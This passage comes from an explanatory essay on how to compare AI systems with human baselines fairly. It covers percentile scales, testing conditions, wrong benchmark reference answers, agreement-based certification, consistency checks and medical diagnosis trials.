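2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and tools.
3. For each faculty, the researchers calculate the percentage of people that the AI outperforms.

The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma). Burnell and colleagues want to cover a wide range of human ability, but they also want results that are relevant to real tasks, which often require knowledge people gain through schooling and by adulthood.

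Reporting a separate percentile for each faculty prevents a strength in one from hiding a weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues say that an AI below the median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks, while one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They would still want to scrutinize the second AI further, since no practical sample contains the full range of human ability. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify.

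The rule about tools is hard to apply. If an AI can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its searching rather than its memory. But an AI without its usual tools isn't the product that people use. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system and give people at least the same tools. By that standard, an AI that searches the web should be compared with the adult who has web search, and its 28-point lead over people answering from memory comes from an unfair comparison.

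The paper contains profiles of three hypothetical systems but no results for real ones. Its percentiles would also be less informative to a chatbot user than an error rate. Suppose the human average on a test is 88% and an AI scores 90%. If people's scores are tightly bunched, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the AI is at the 84th percentile. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it is at the 58th. The AI makes the same number of mistakes in both cases. The faculties are also broad. "Memory" includes legal, financial and medical knowledge, so a high percentile for memory would not show that the AI knows the rules on rent deposits.

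### A scale for the whole world

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use everyone alive as the comparison group. They give a question the level

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly, and the base B determines how much rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can answer is at level 1, and one that only one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. Researchers could then describe an AI by the level of question it can handle, even on benchmarks that no human has taken.

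Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate p. They start with questions from tests that many people have taken, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and the reasoning test ICAR. The model receives a question, a description of the people who took the test and the share who got it right. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds who took PISA correctly worked out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The model then estimates what share of the world's population would get it right.

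To check the method, the researchers gave models the results of one subgroup, such as the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

The paper's own figures give some reason to object to having a language model do the extrapolating. Assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup gives an average error of about 7 points on ICAR and 13 on TIMSS. The models cut that error roughly in half on ICAR, but three of the five did worse than the assumption on TIMSS. Extrapolating from test-takers to the whole world is a bigger step, and nobody can check the result. On a set of TIMSS questions, one model's estimates for the world were 9 points away from the pupils' actual results on average, while the other four models' estimates were 43 to 45 points away, so the first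 model's estimates must have differed from the others' by more than 30 points on average.

The models' estimates also matched the real results much better in some countries than in others. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues see this as a sign that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows. Most of the world's population lives outside the English-speaking countries where it works best.

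Even a perfect estimate of p would not settle which humans to compare with. The researchers note that "the world" includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so AI may reach the world average more easily than the average of educated, healthy adults. The scale also suits reasoning better than local knowledge. Perhaps one person in 1,000 worldwide could state the notice period for an English tenancy, which would put the question at level 3, but any housing adviser in England should know the answer.

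### Time, tools and fair conditions

The same people can produce very different baselines. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer questions about pictures, such as where one object is in relation to another. People saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after seeing the picture. In the main study, every question had two answer options.

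| Time with the picture | Question after the picture | Question before the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 67% right | 69% right |
| As long as they liked | 76% right | 81% right |

Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat people in the hardest condition and 6 beat them in the easiest. Hardly anyone would choose an 80-millisecond glimpse as a fair baseline, so the gap between those counts exaggerates how much the choice of baseline matters. But reading the question first raised people's accuracy by 5 points even when they had unlimited time, and benchmark reports rarely make clear whether people saw the question first. Kang and colleagues looked at 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 gave a time limit.

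People can do better than even the 81%. V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human score of 99%, but people in this study scored 61% on a sample of its questions. The question sets and formats differed, but Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see on a screen where people couldn't zoom. They recommend allowing zoom in such tests, or stating that the display limited the human score.

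Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains why such details matter by distinguishing what a creature knows (competence) from what it does in a given test (performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, as if surprised. They seem to know about gravity but lack the motor control to show it. Working around such limits doesn't always reveal a hidden ability. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language in case its vocal tract kept it from speaking, but it still failed to master grammar.

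Firestone offers three guidelines for comparing people and machines: limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, and adapt the task to each when the same task would not be fair to both. The second guideline applies to images that look like noise to people but that a machine labels "armadillo". The machine has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can say "that's just noise". In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the machine's labels, and people picked the same label as the machine more often than chance would predict.

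Researchers who design tests can also expect too much of people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". Someone who dismisses a chatbot because it got one tax rule wrong may be assuming that a human adviser never would. Testing advisers on the same questions would show whether that is true, provided the test doesn't tire them out. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without getting tired. A person who answers 1,000 questions in a row will probably do worse on the last hundred, so dividing the questions among several people is better.

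For a chatbot user, performance matters more than competence. If a tenant gets a wrong answer, it doesn't help that the model would have answered correctly with a different prompt. Competence matters more to researchers who want to know whether changing the prompt or the tools would fix a failure.

An AI and a group of people can get the same score while making different mistakes. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, call an AI "human-level" if it is as accurate as people, and "human-like" if it also shows similar errors and uncertainty. In the study by Kang and colleagues, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 of the 960 questions that most people got wrong in the easiest condition, and every model missed some questions that most people got right. A human-level AI that isn't human-like may be wrong on questions where its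 users see no need to check its answers.

### Which questions, and how to score them

In the invented parking example from the background section, the helpline would have made fewer mistakes than the chatbot if more than two fifths of the questions, instead of one fifth, had been about recent rule changes. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, warns that we can learn little from a success rate unless we know how hard the questions were. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each kind of question, so users can look up the kind they ask.

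It might seem too obvious to mention that people and machines should answer the same questions. But before ChatGPT, AI systems had already overtaken the published human scores on several tests of language understanding, and Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that many of those scores came from quite different tests. On SuperGLUE, a well-known set of ten language tasks, the best systems beat people on six. The old rankings no longer matter, since models have improved so much, but the faults behind them are easy to repeat:

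- **Different questions.** On most tasks, people answered a sample of 100 questions while the systems answered all of them. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, that sample was 3% of the test.
- **Different ways of combining answers.** Most tasks used a majority vote among several people, but one used the average of individual scores.
- **Uneven pay.** Hourly pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75, and the makers of some tasks didn't disclose it. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some of the human scores.
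- **Missing details.** Reports often left out who the people were and what instructions they had.

Some of the reference answers were wrong too. Not all of these faults favoured the machines. A majority vote usually raises the human score, and a random sample of questions is as likely to be too easy as too hard. But the sample was still too small, with people scoring 89.0% on 100 BoolQ questions and the best system scoring 92.4% on the full set. The margin of error on 100 questions is about 6 points, so the system's lead could easily be chance. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but added that nobody had shown humans to be better either.

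### Two people per task

Small baselines are still common, partly because skilled people's time is expensive. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models build AI agents for businesses, such as one that checks suppliers' invoices against their contracts. For each of seven tasks, two people also built an agent, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared their scores, out of 1, with the average of three agents built by Opus 4.8 without human help.

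| Task | The two people's scores | AI's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for policy violations | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Handling airline bookings | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Helping bank customers | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

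The AI beat the weaker person on four tasks, the average of the two on three, and the stronger person on one. Someone could therefore describe it as better or worse than humans on most tasks by choosing which person's results to cite. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this by calling each attempt a comparison point, and they conclude that neither side is consistently ahead.

Two people are too few to estimate the human average precisely. For the customer calls, the usual 95% confidence interval for that average covers the entire scale from 0 to 1. In general, if people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average is 7 points with two people and 1 point with 100. At four hours per attempt, though, testing 100 people on each of the seven tasks would take 2,800 hours of skilled work.

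The people in the table had help from Opus 4.8, the same model they competed against, so the table compares Opus 4.8 with and without a person. The AI's average also excludes failed attempts, which count as zero in the benchmark's main results.

### What a human baseline should report

Readers can correct for many of these choices if they know about them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Their rules for human baselines would suit most other subjects. At a minimum, a report should give the number of people, their qualifications, their scores, and the time and resources they had. A report earns full credit if it also covers recruitment, the uncertainty of the scores, any differences between the human and AI versions of the test, how the researchers motivated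 people, and how long people actually spent on a typical question.

The standard assesses how well a company reports its tests, so a badly designed baseline can still earn full credit, although readers can spot the bad design from the reported details. McCaslin and colleagues worry that unmotivated participants will make a dangerous AI look more capable relative to experts than it is. The same weak baseline would make a product look good in an advertisement.

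The standard allows companies to leave out a human baseline if they explain why it would be impractical or uninformative and offer another point of comparison, such as scores that a panel of experts agrees would be worrying. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps, such as missing example questions and too little detail about how testers had prompted the models.

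The list below combines these rules with recommendations by Kang and colleagues and by Declerck and colleagues. The second column shows what a report on the invented tenancy test might contain if the comparison group were adults with web search.

| What to report | Tenancy example |
|---|---|
| Who took part and how the researchers found them | 120 adults who rent in England, from an online survey panel; few were over 65 |
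| Time allowed and time spent | Up to 10 minutes per question; 6 minutes on average |
| Tools | Any website, but no chatbots or AI summaries |
| Pay and incentives | £15 an hour, plus 50p for each right answer |
| Differences from the AI's test | Each person answered 50 of the 1,000 questions; the AI answered all of them |
| How the researchers combined the answers | Average of individual scores, with no voting |
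| Results, with uncertainty | 88% right (95% confidence interval 86–90%), 4% "I don't know", 1.2% severe errors |
| Variation between people | The middle half scored between 82% and 95% |
| The AI's version, tools and number of attempts | The version on public release, with web search; five attempts at each question |
| Individual answers | Published without names, so that others can score them differently |

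## Scoring AI when the reference answers come from people

Even with a well-chosen human baseline, a benchmark has to score both the humans and the AI against a reference answer, which it counts as correct. That answer is often a human judgement too, such as a majority vote of crowdworkers or one specialist's solution. If those people got a question wrong, the benchmark marks the right answer as wrong and gives an AI credit for repeating their mistake.

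*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. Let θ be the share of an AI's answers that are really right, s the chance that human graders accept a right answer, and α the chance that they accept a wrong one. The measured accuracy is then

r = s × θ + α × (1 − θ)

Suppose graders accept 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An AI that is right 90% of the time would score 87.5%, and one that is always right would score 95%. An AI that always gave the answers the graders believe would score 100%, even if some of those answers were wrong. An AI's true accuracy can be calculated from its score, but only after measuring how often the graders accept right and wrong answers on questions with known answers. The graders must also be equally likely to accept every AI's errors, which won't be the case if one AI makes the same mistakes as they do.

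### Wrong answers in well-known benchmarks

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has been a standard test of image recognition since 2012. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel the 50,000 photographs that researchers use to test models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the photographs showed objects from more than one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" came from a wildlife biologist in Utah and showed a sidewinder.

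With the new labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, and two other general-purpose models gained about as much. Specialised models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2 points, and the most accurate of them, EVA-02, gained 0.05. Some of these gains come from accepting any of several objects in a picture as the correct answer. But the difference between the two groups suggests that the specialised models had been marked correct for reproducing ImageNet's labelling mistakes.

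Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, has similar problems. The research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. An update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, then did its own check and put the error rate at 18%. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections affected only the explanation for an answer, but models' scores still rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong.

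Hard tests are especially prone to wrong reference answers because their makers often keep only the questions that current models fail. A model can fail because the question is hard or because the reference answer is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found 1,892 ImageNet photographs that all 66 models failed. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11% of all the photographs.

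Correcting the reference answers can change many individual grades while barely changing the overall score. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of pictures that an earlier model misclassified, about half of them from ImageNet. On that half, accepting only labels that annotators had confirmed raised the best model's score from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for 26% of its supposed errors and lost credit for 13% of its supposed successes because it had named something that wasn't in the picture.

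Programming benchmarks have the same weakness because people write the tests, even though a computer runs them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models add features to real software. Five experienced engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken. A separate review using AI agents put the number at 200. Some tests failed correct programs because they checked for details missing from the instructions, and others were so lax that incomplete programs passed.

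Overall, OpenAI estimates that 30% of the tasks are broken. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if that estimate is right, they pass at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark after giving up on an older one, but has now retracted the recommendation. In the older benchmark, at least 59.4% of the often-failed problems OpenAI audited had faulty tests, according to *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

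### Certifying a model without an answer key

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, ask whether one can prove that a model beats people when the only reference answers come from people. Their method needs only two numbers, both based on how often answers agree.

One is a ceiling on human accuracy. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely as usual to be right, as one would expect if some questions are easier than others. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs, including each annotator paired with themselves, gives

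average human accuracy ≤ U = √(average agreement over all pairs)

The other number, L, is a lower bound on the model's accuracy. It is the share of questions on which the model matches the pooled human answer, such as the majority vote. Some of those matches are errors, because the pooled answer is sometimes wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that when it is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, including the pooled one. The model's right answers that don't match then outnumber its wrong answers that do, so its true accuracy is at least L.

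If L is greater than U, the model is more accurate than the average annotator, though not necessarily more accurate than the best annotator or the majority vote. If L is smaller, the comparison is inconclusive, because the model's accuracy may be higher than L and the average annotator's may be lower than U.

Suppose five annotators answer the same questions and any two agree 80% of the time. Pairing each annotator with all five, including themselves, gives 25 pairs. The 5 self-pairs always agree and the other 20 agree at the 80% rate, so the average agreement is (5 + 20 × 0.8) ÷ 25 = 0.84. The square root gives U = 0.917. A model that agrees with the majority 93% of the time passes because it exceeds U by 1.3 points.

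Those agreement rates come from a limited number of questions, N, so the margin could be luck. Xu and colleagues calculate a minimum level of confidence:

confidence = 1 − exp(−2N × t_u²) − exp(−2N × t_l²)

Here t_u allows for sampling error in the agreement among people, and t_l allows for sampling error in L. The simple method sets t_u to half the margin, (L − U) ÷ 2 = 0.0067, which leaves t_l = L − √(U² + t_u) = 0.0098.

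| Questions | exp(−2N × t_u²) | exp(−2N × t_l²) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | almost 0 | over 99.9% |

The 45% is a guaranteed minimum, so it doesn't mean that the model is probably worse than people. It comes from an inequality that holds for any pattern of answers, which makes it very cautious. The paper's second method chooses the best split between t_u and t_l, which raises the minimum to about 59%. An ordinary calculation would put the margin at three standard errors or more, which most researchers would accept as strong evidence.

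Including the self-pairs also makes the test harder to pass. Without them, U falls to √0.8 = 0.894, and the simple method gives 99.8% confidence with the same 10,000 questions. Xu and colleagues calculate their published confidence scores without self-pairs, although U is then a proven ceiling only if all the annotators are equally accurate. Unequal accuracy makes little difference here, since a standard deviation of 10 points would raise the ceiling only to 0.896.

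One of their real tests has 10,000 pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The ceiling for the average annotator was 90.4% with self-pairs and 87.9% without. A 2020 model called SemBERT matched the pooled answer 91.9% of the time, which gave a confidence of 99.97% that it was better than the average annotator. On a five-grade test of how positive a piece of text is, the ceiling was 66% even without self-pairs and the best model scored 59%, so the method couldn't certify any model as better.

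### When the model shares people's mistakes

The certificate depends on the assumption about questions that people get wrong. Xu and colleagues tested this assumption by having people and models name the most common colour or shape in computer-generated pictures. When the pooled human answer about shapes was wrong, the weaker of two models was right 58% of the time, so the assumption held. But these models had learned from generated examples, so they had no human answers to imitate. A chatbot may share the misconceptions of the people who wrote the reference answers.

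It is easy to construct a case where this breaks the method. Give the five annotators 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On 100 of them, a misconception leads three of the five to the wrong answer. On another 350, one annotator slips, and on the remaining 550 everyone is right. The average agreement between two annotators is 80%, as before, so U is still 0.917, and the average annotator is right 87% of the time. Here are three models that all match the majority on 930 questions:

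| Majority wrong: model repeats the error | Majority right: model agrees | Matches the majority | Truly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 93% | 97% |
| 50 of 100 | 880 of 900 | 93% | 93% |
| 90 of 100 | 840 of 900 | 93% | 85% |

All three models pass, but the third is less accurate than the average annotator. Adding questions wouldn't fix this, because the confidence formula covers only sampling error. With 100,000 questions of the same kind, the third model would pass with over 99.9% confidence.

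ImageNet's two sets of labels make it possible to check the assumption on a real model. In the study by Volkov and colleagues, 4,150 photographs had a wrong original label but showed something from the 1,000 categories. EVA-02 named a correct object in 34% of them. Its overall scores on the old and new labels imply that it repeated the wrong label in at least 33%. The share is that low only if EVA-02 never named a different valid object in the 15,279 other pictures with several objects. About 25 such cases would break the assumption, so it almost certainly fails for this model. GPT-5.4 is much less accurate than EVA-02 overall, but it was right on 44% of the 4,150.

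Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a more extreme case. They looked for wrong reference answers by comparing 114 models of different ability. Better models match a correct reference answer more often, even on hard questions, but tend to match a wrong one less often. One reward model, a program that scores other models' answers, matched the wrong reference answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its makers had tuned it to them. An ordinary leaderboard would count those matches as correct answers.

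People who see a model's answers can also adopt its mistakes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), groups of five people labelled quotations, and the majority decided which labels counted as correct. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who hadn't seen its suggestions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unwarranted labels. It scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen them. The task is subjective, so the unaided labels aren't certain to be right either, but agreement that comes from showing people the model's answers is poor evidence that those answers are right.

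### Looking for contradictions

When there is no trusted answer, researchers can still look for answers that can't all be right. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general test. Researchers find questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then check whether the model's answers are related in that way.

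"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Swapping the two players' positions shouldn't change the rating, and in 400,000 positions it changed by more than 0.05 only 0.4% of the time. Rotating or reflecting boards without pawns shouldn't change it either, but doing so shifted the rating by more than 0.05 in 20% of artificial positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to zero after the move Leela itself recommended.

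The other two tests used language models that are now old. GPT-4 forecast sporting records that got worse in later years, which a record can't do. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a defendant bail when the researchers added crimes to the person's criminal record.

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't show which. It also puts a minimum on the error rate. If answers are grouped into pairs that don't overlap, and 10% of the pairs contain a contradiction, at least 5% of the answers are wrong. Consistency checks can't put a maximum on the error rate, because a model that repeats a myth and everything that follows from it will never contradict itself. Fluri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent models can't be trusted for correctness. That is a fair warning about individual answers, but Leela, an inconsistent chess engine, still judges most positions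 better than any person who might overrule it. A comparison with humans would have to put the same pairs of questions to people, who also contradict themselves.

### Waiting for the outcome, or letting a computer check

Researchers can eventually check forecasts against what happened, so the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion. A single outcome is weak evidence, but the average Brier score over hundreds of forecasts can show whether a model or a group of people did better. However, the company may have replaced the model by the time the outcomes are known.

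Some outcomes can never be observed. Fluri and colleagues point out that if a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have reoffended. An AI scored only on the people whom judges released may therefore look better or worse than it would if scored on everyone. Outcomes can also be too coarse to assess individual decisions. Winning a chess game shows that a program played well overall, but not which of its moves were mistakes.

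In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A proof that passes is correct even if every expert expected the opposite, so this is the one method here that can fully credit an AI for being right where people are wrong. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend, since a small slip can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. A failed proof attempt also doesn't show that the statement is false.

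Software tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases that someone thought of. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers judged that tests that checked too little were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The AI agents had put the figure at 4.1%.

### Asking experts to settle disagreements

For most questions about health, law or language, the best available check is a careful expert. It makes sense to start with the questions on which the AI and the people disagree, because only those can show which is more accurate. When both give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong.

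The third model in the table above disagrees with the majority on 70 of the 1,000 questions. Experts who settle these correctly will find that the model is right on 10 and the majority on 60. This puts the majority ahead by 50 questions in 1,000, which is the true difference between its 90% accuracy and the model's 85%. But if the experts assume that all the shared answers are right, they will put the majority at 99% and the model at 94%, because they never see the 90 errors the two have in common. To estimate how often either one is wrong, they also need to check a random sample of the shared answers. In a sample of 100, they should find about ten errors.

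Many audits leave out that second step. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) corrected a test of which meaning a word has in a sentence. A panel of models picked out suspicious questions, three professional lexicographers reviewed them independently, and a two-thirds majority decided. The review changed 211 reference answers and removed 56 questions, but this method could easily miss errors that the models shared with the original annotators.

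The experts also need to be right, and they may disagree. On the hard questions, the three lexicographers' agreement was only 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed partly because the dictionary split words into finer meanings than even professionals could tell apart. With broader meanings, the lexicographers agreed more and the models scored higher. If experts can't agree after careful review, the question may not have a single right answer, and a benchmark should drop it or accept several answers.

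Experts judging between human and AI answers shouldn't know which came from the AI, and they should be willing to side with the AI. Volkov and colleagues report that when GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators on difficult photographs, the annotators accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. Using either the annotators' original answers or GPT-4o's as the answer key would have produced many wrong verdicts.

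Sometimes no single expert knows enough to pick the right answer, but several specialists can each rule one out. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial knowledge. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, with each equally likely to be ruled out. A model that answers wrongly will pick the ruled-out option a third of the time, so if it picks that option on 4% of all questions, it must be wrong on about 12%. Multiplying by three triples the sampling error, so this method needs more questions than a full answer key would to be equally precise. It also relies on the specialists ruling out only wrong answers.

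## Testing claims that AI is better than humans

A claim that AI beats humans is easier to judge if we know which people the AI beat, under what conditions, on what measure, and who used its answers. Medicine is the best field in which to see why these details matter, because researchers have compared AI with doctors, patients and normal screening practice, and have got very different results.

### Rare diseases and generalist doctors

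In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The test-taker starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders medical tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers the questions and makes up plausible results for medical tests that the published case doesn't mention. A second model compares the test-taker's diagnosis with the published one.

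Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single model play five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who vetoes wasteful tests. Using OpenAI's o3, it got 80% of the cases right at about $2,400 per case, and a more expensive version got 85.5% right at $7,184. Twenty-one doctors averaged 19.9% at $2,963 per case, and the best of them reached 41%. Microsoft AI announced the result under the title *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*.

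A gap of 60 points is too wide to be explained by luck or marking errors. When doctors re-marked 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the marking model's marks on only five. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, which were the only ones given to the doctors it was compared with, and most of those cases appeared after the models' training ended.

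But the doctors were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and they had to work without search engines. The ban made sense because the published cases are online, but it meant that the doctors worked largely from memory. In practice they would refer many of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether the AI should be compared with a single doctor or with a hospital's whole team.

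The test also included no healthy patients, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people who see a doctor about a headache have a dangerous disease. A system that detects 85% of dangerous diseases but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the other patients would correctly flag 8 or 9 people and wrongly flag about 50. The study supports the claim that MAI-DxO solves rare published cases far more often than unaided generalists do, which is impressive, but it doesn't show whether MAI-DxO would do better or worse than this hypothetical system in an ordinary clinic.

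It also matters who ran the test. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of the boldest claims that AI is better than humans come from the companies that make the systems. One of their examples is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than a human expert's on just under half of the tasks. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't show how often the model did better.

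### Second opinions in an emergency department

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) called their preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The 2026 version in *Science* has the same title without the word "superhuman", according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026).

The change was wise, because some of the preprint's results don't support its claim of superhuman performance in every experiment. On six classic cases, OpenAI's o1-preview had a median score of 97%, against 74% for doctors with their usual resources, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The model was also not significantly better than doctors at listing diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

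The most realistic experiment used the records of 79 patients from a Boston emergency department. The later model o1 and two senior doctors each gave a second opinion at three points in each patient's stay. Two other doctors graded the opinions and could rarely tell which came from an AI. The table shows how often the opinions included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
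|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First examination by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better doctor on arrival and three more on admission. Gaps of that size could be due to chance, and the three rows aren't separate wins because they all describe the same patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives similar figures for the published version, 67% for the AI and 55% for physicians.

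The experiment shows that a model can work from real hospital records, which Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, calls the big conclusion in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But two doctors can't represent a whole profession, and diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors often decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

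Headlines also make such wins look more typical than they are. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. According to a summary in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), models beat people in only 33% of the review's head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Many of the models in the review are now old, so the share would probably be higher today.

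### When patients ask the questions

In both of those studies the AI worked without a patient. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports the trial of 1,298 British adults mentioned earlier in connection with warnings. Each person read a scenario, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out, then decided what to do and named the conditions they had considered. Some had to consult one of three chatbots. The rest used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

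| Who named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, at some point in its chat with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user, in their final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop happened partly because users left out necessary information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any more symptoms. The second drop happened because users didn't pick out the right suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were relevant, compared with 39% of those the users listed, so users were hardly better than chance at choosing between them. Users also listed fewer conditions than the chatbots had mentioned, which gave them fewer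 chances to include a relevant one.

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who had one. All groups were about equally good at deciding what to do, with 43% of answers right overall. The models alone got only 56% of those decisions right, so perfect communication between people and models would have helped only to a limited extent.

The trial shows that these three chatbots didn't help ordinary people with common complaints in autumn 2024, but that result may not hold for today's chatbots. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but aren't sure whether users would benefit. Exam scores are a poor guide to how well users will do. On some topics, the models got over 80% of medical exam questions right, while people using them got under 20% of the matching scenarios right.

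A ready-made case skips the stage at which a patient has to work out what is wrong and put it into words. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the "preformulation gap".

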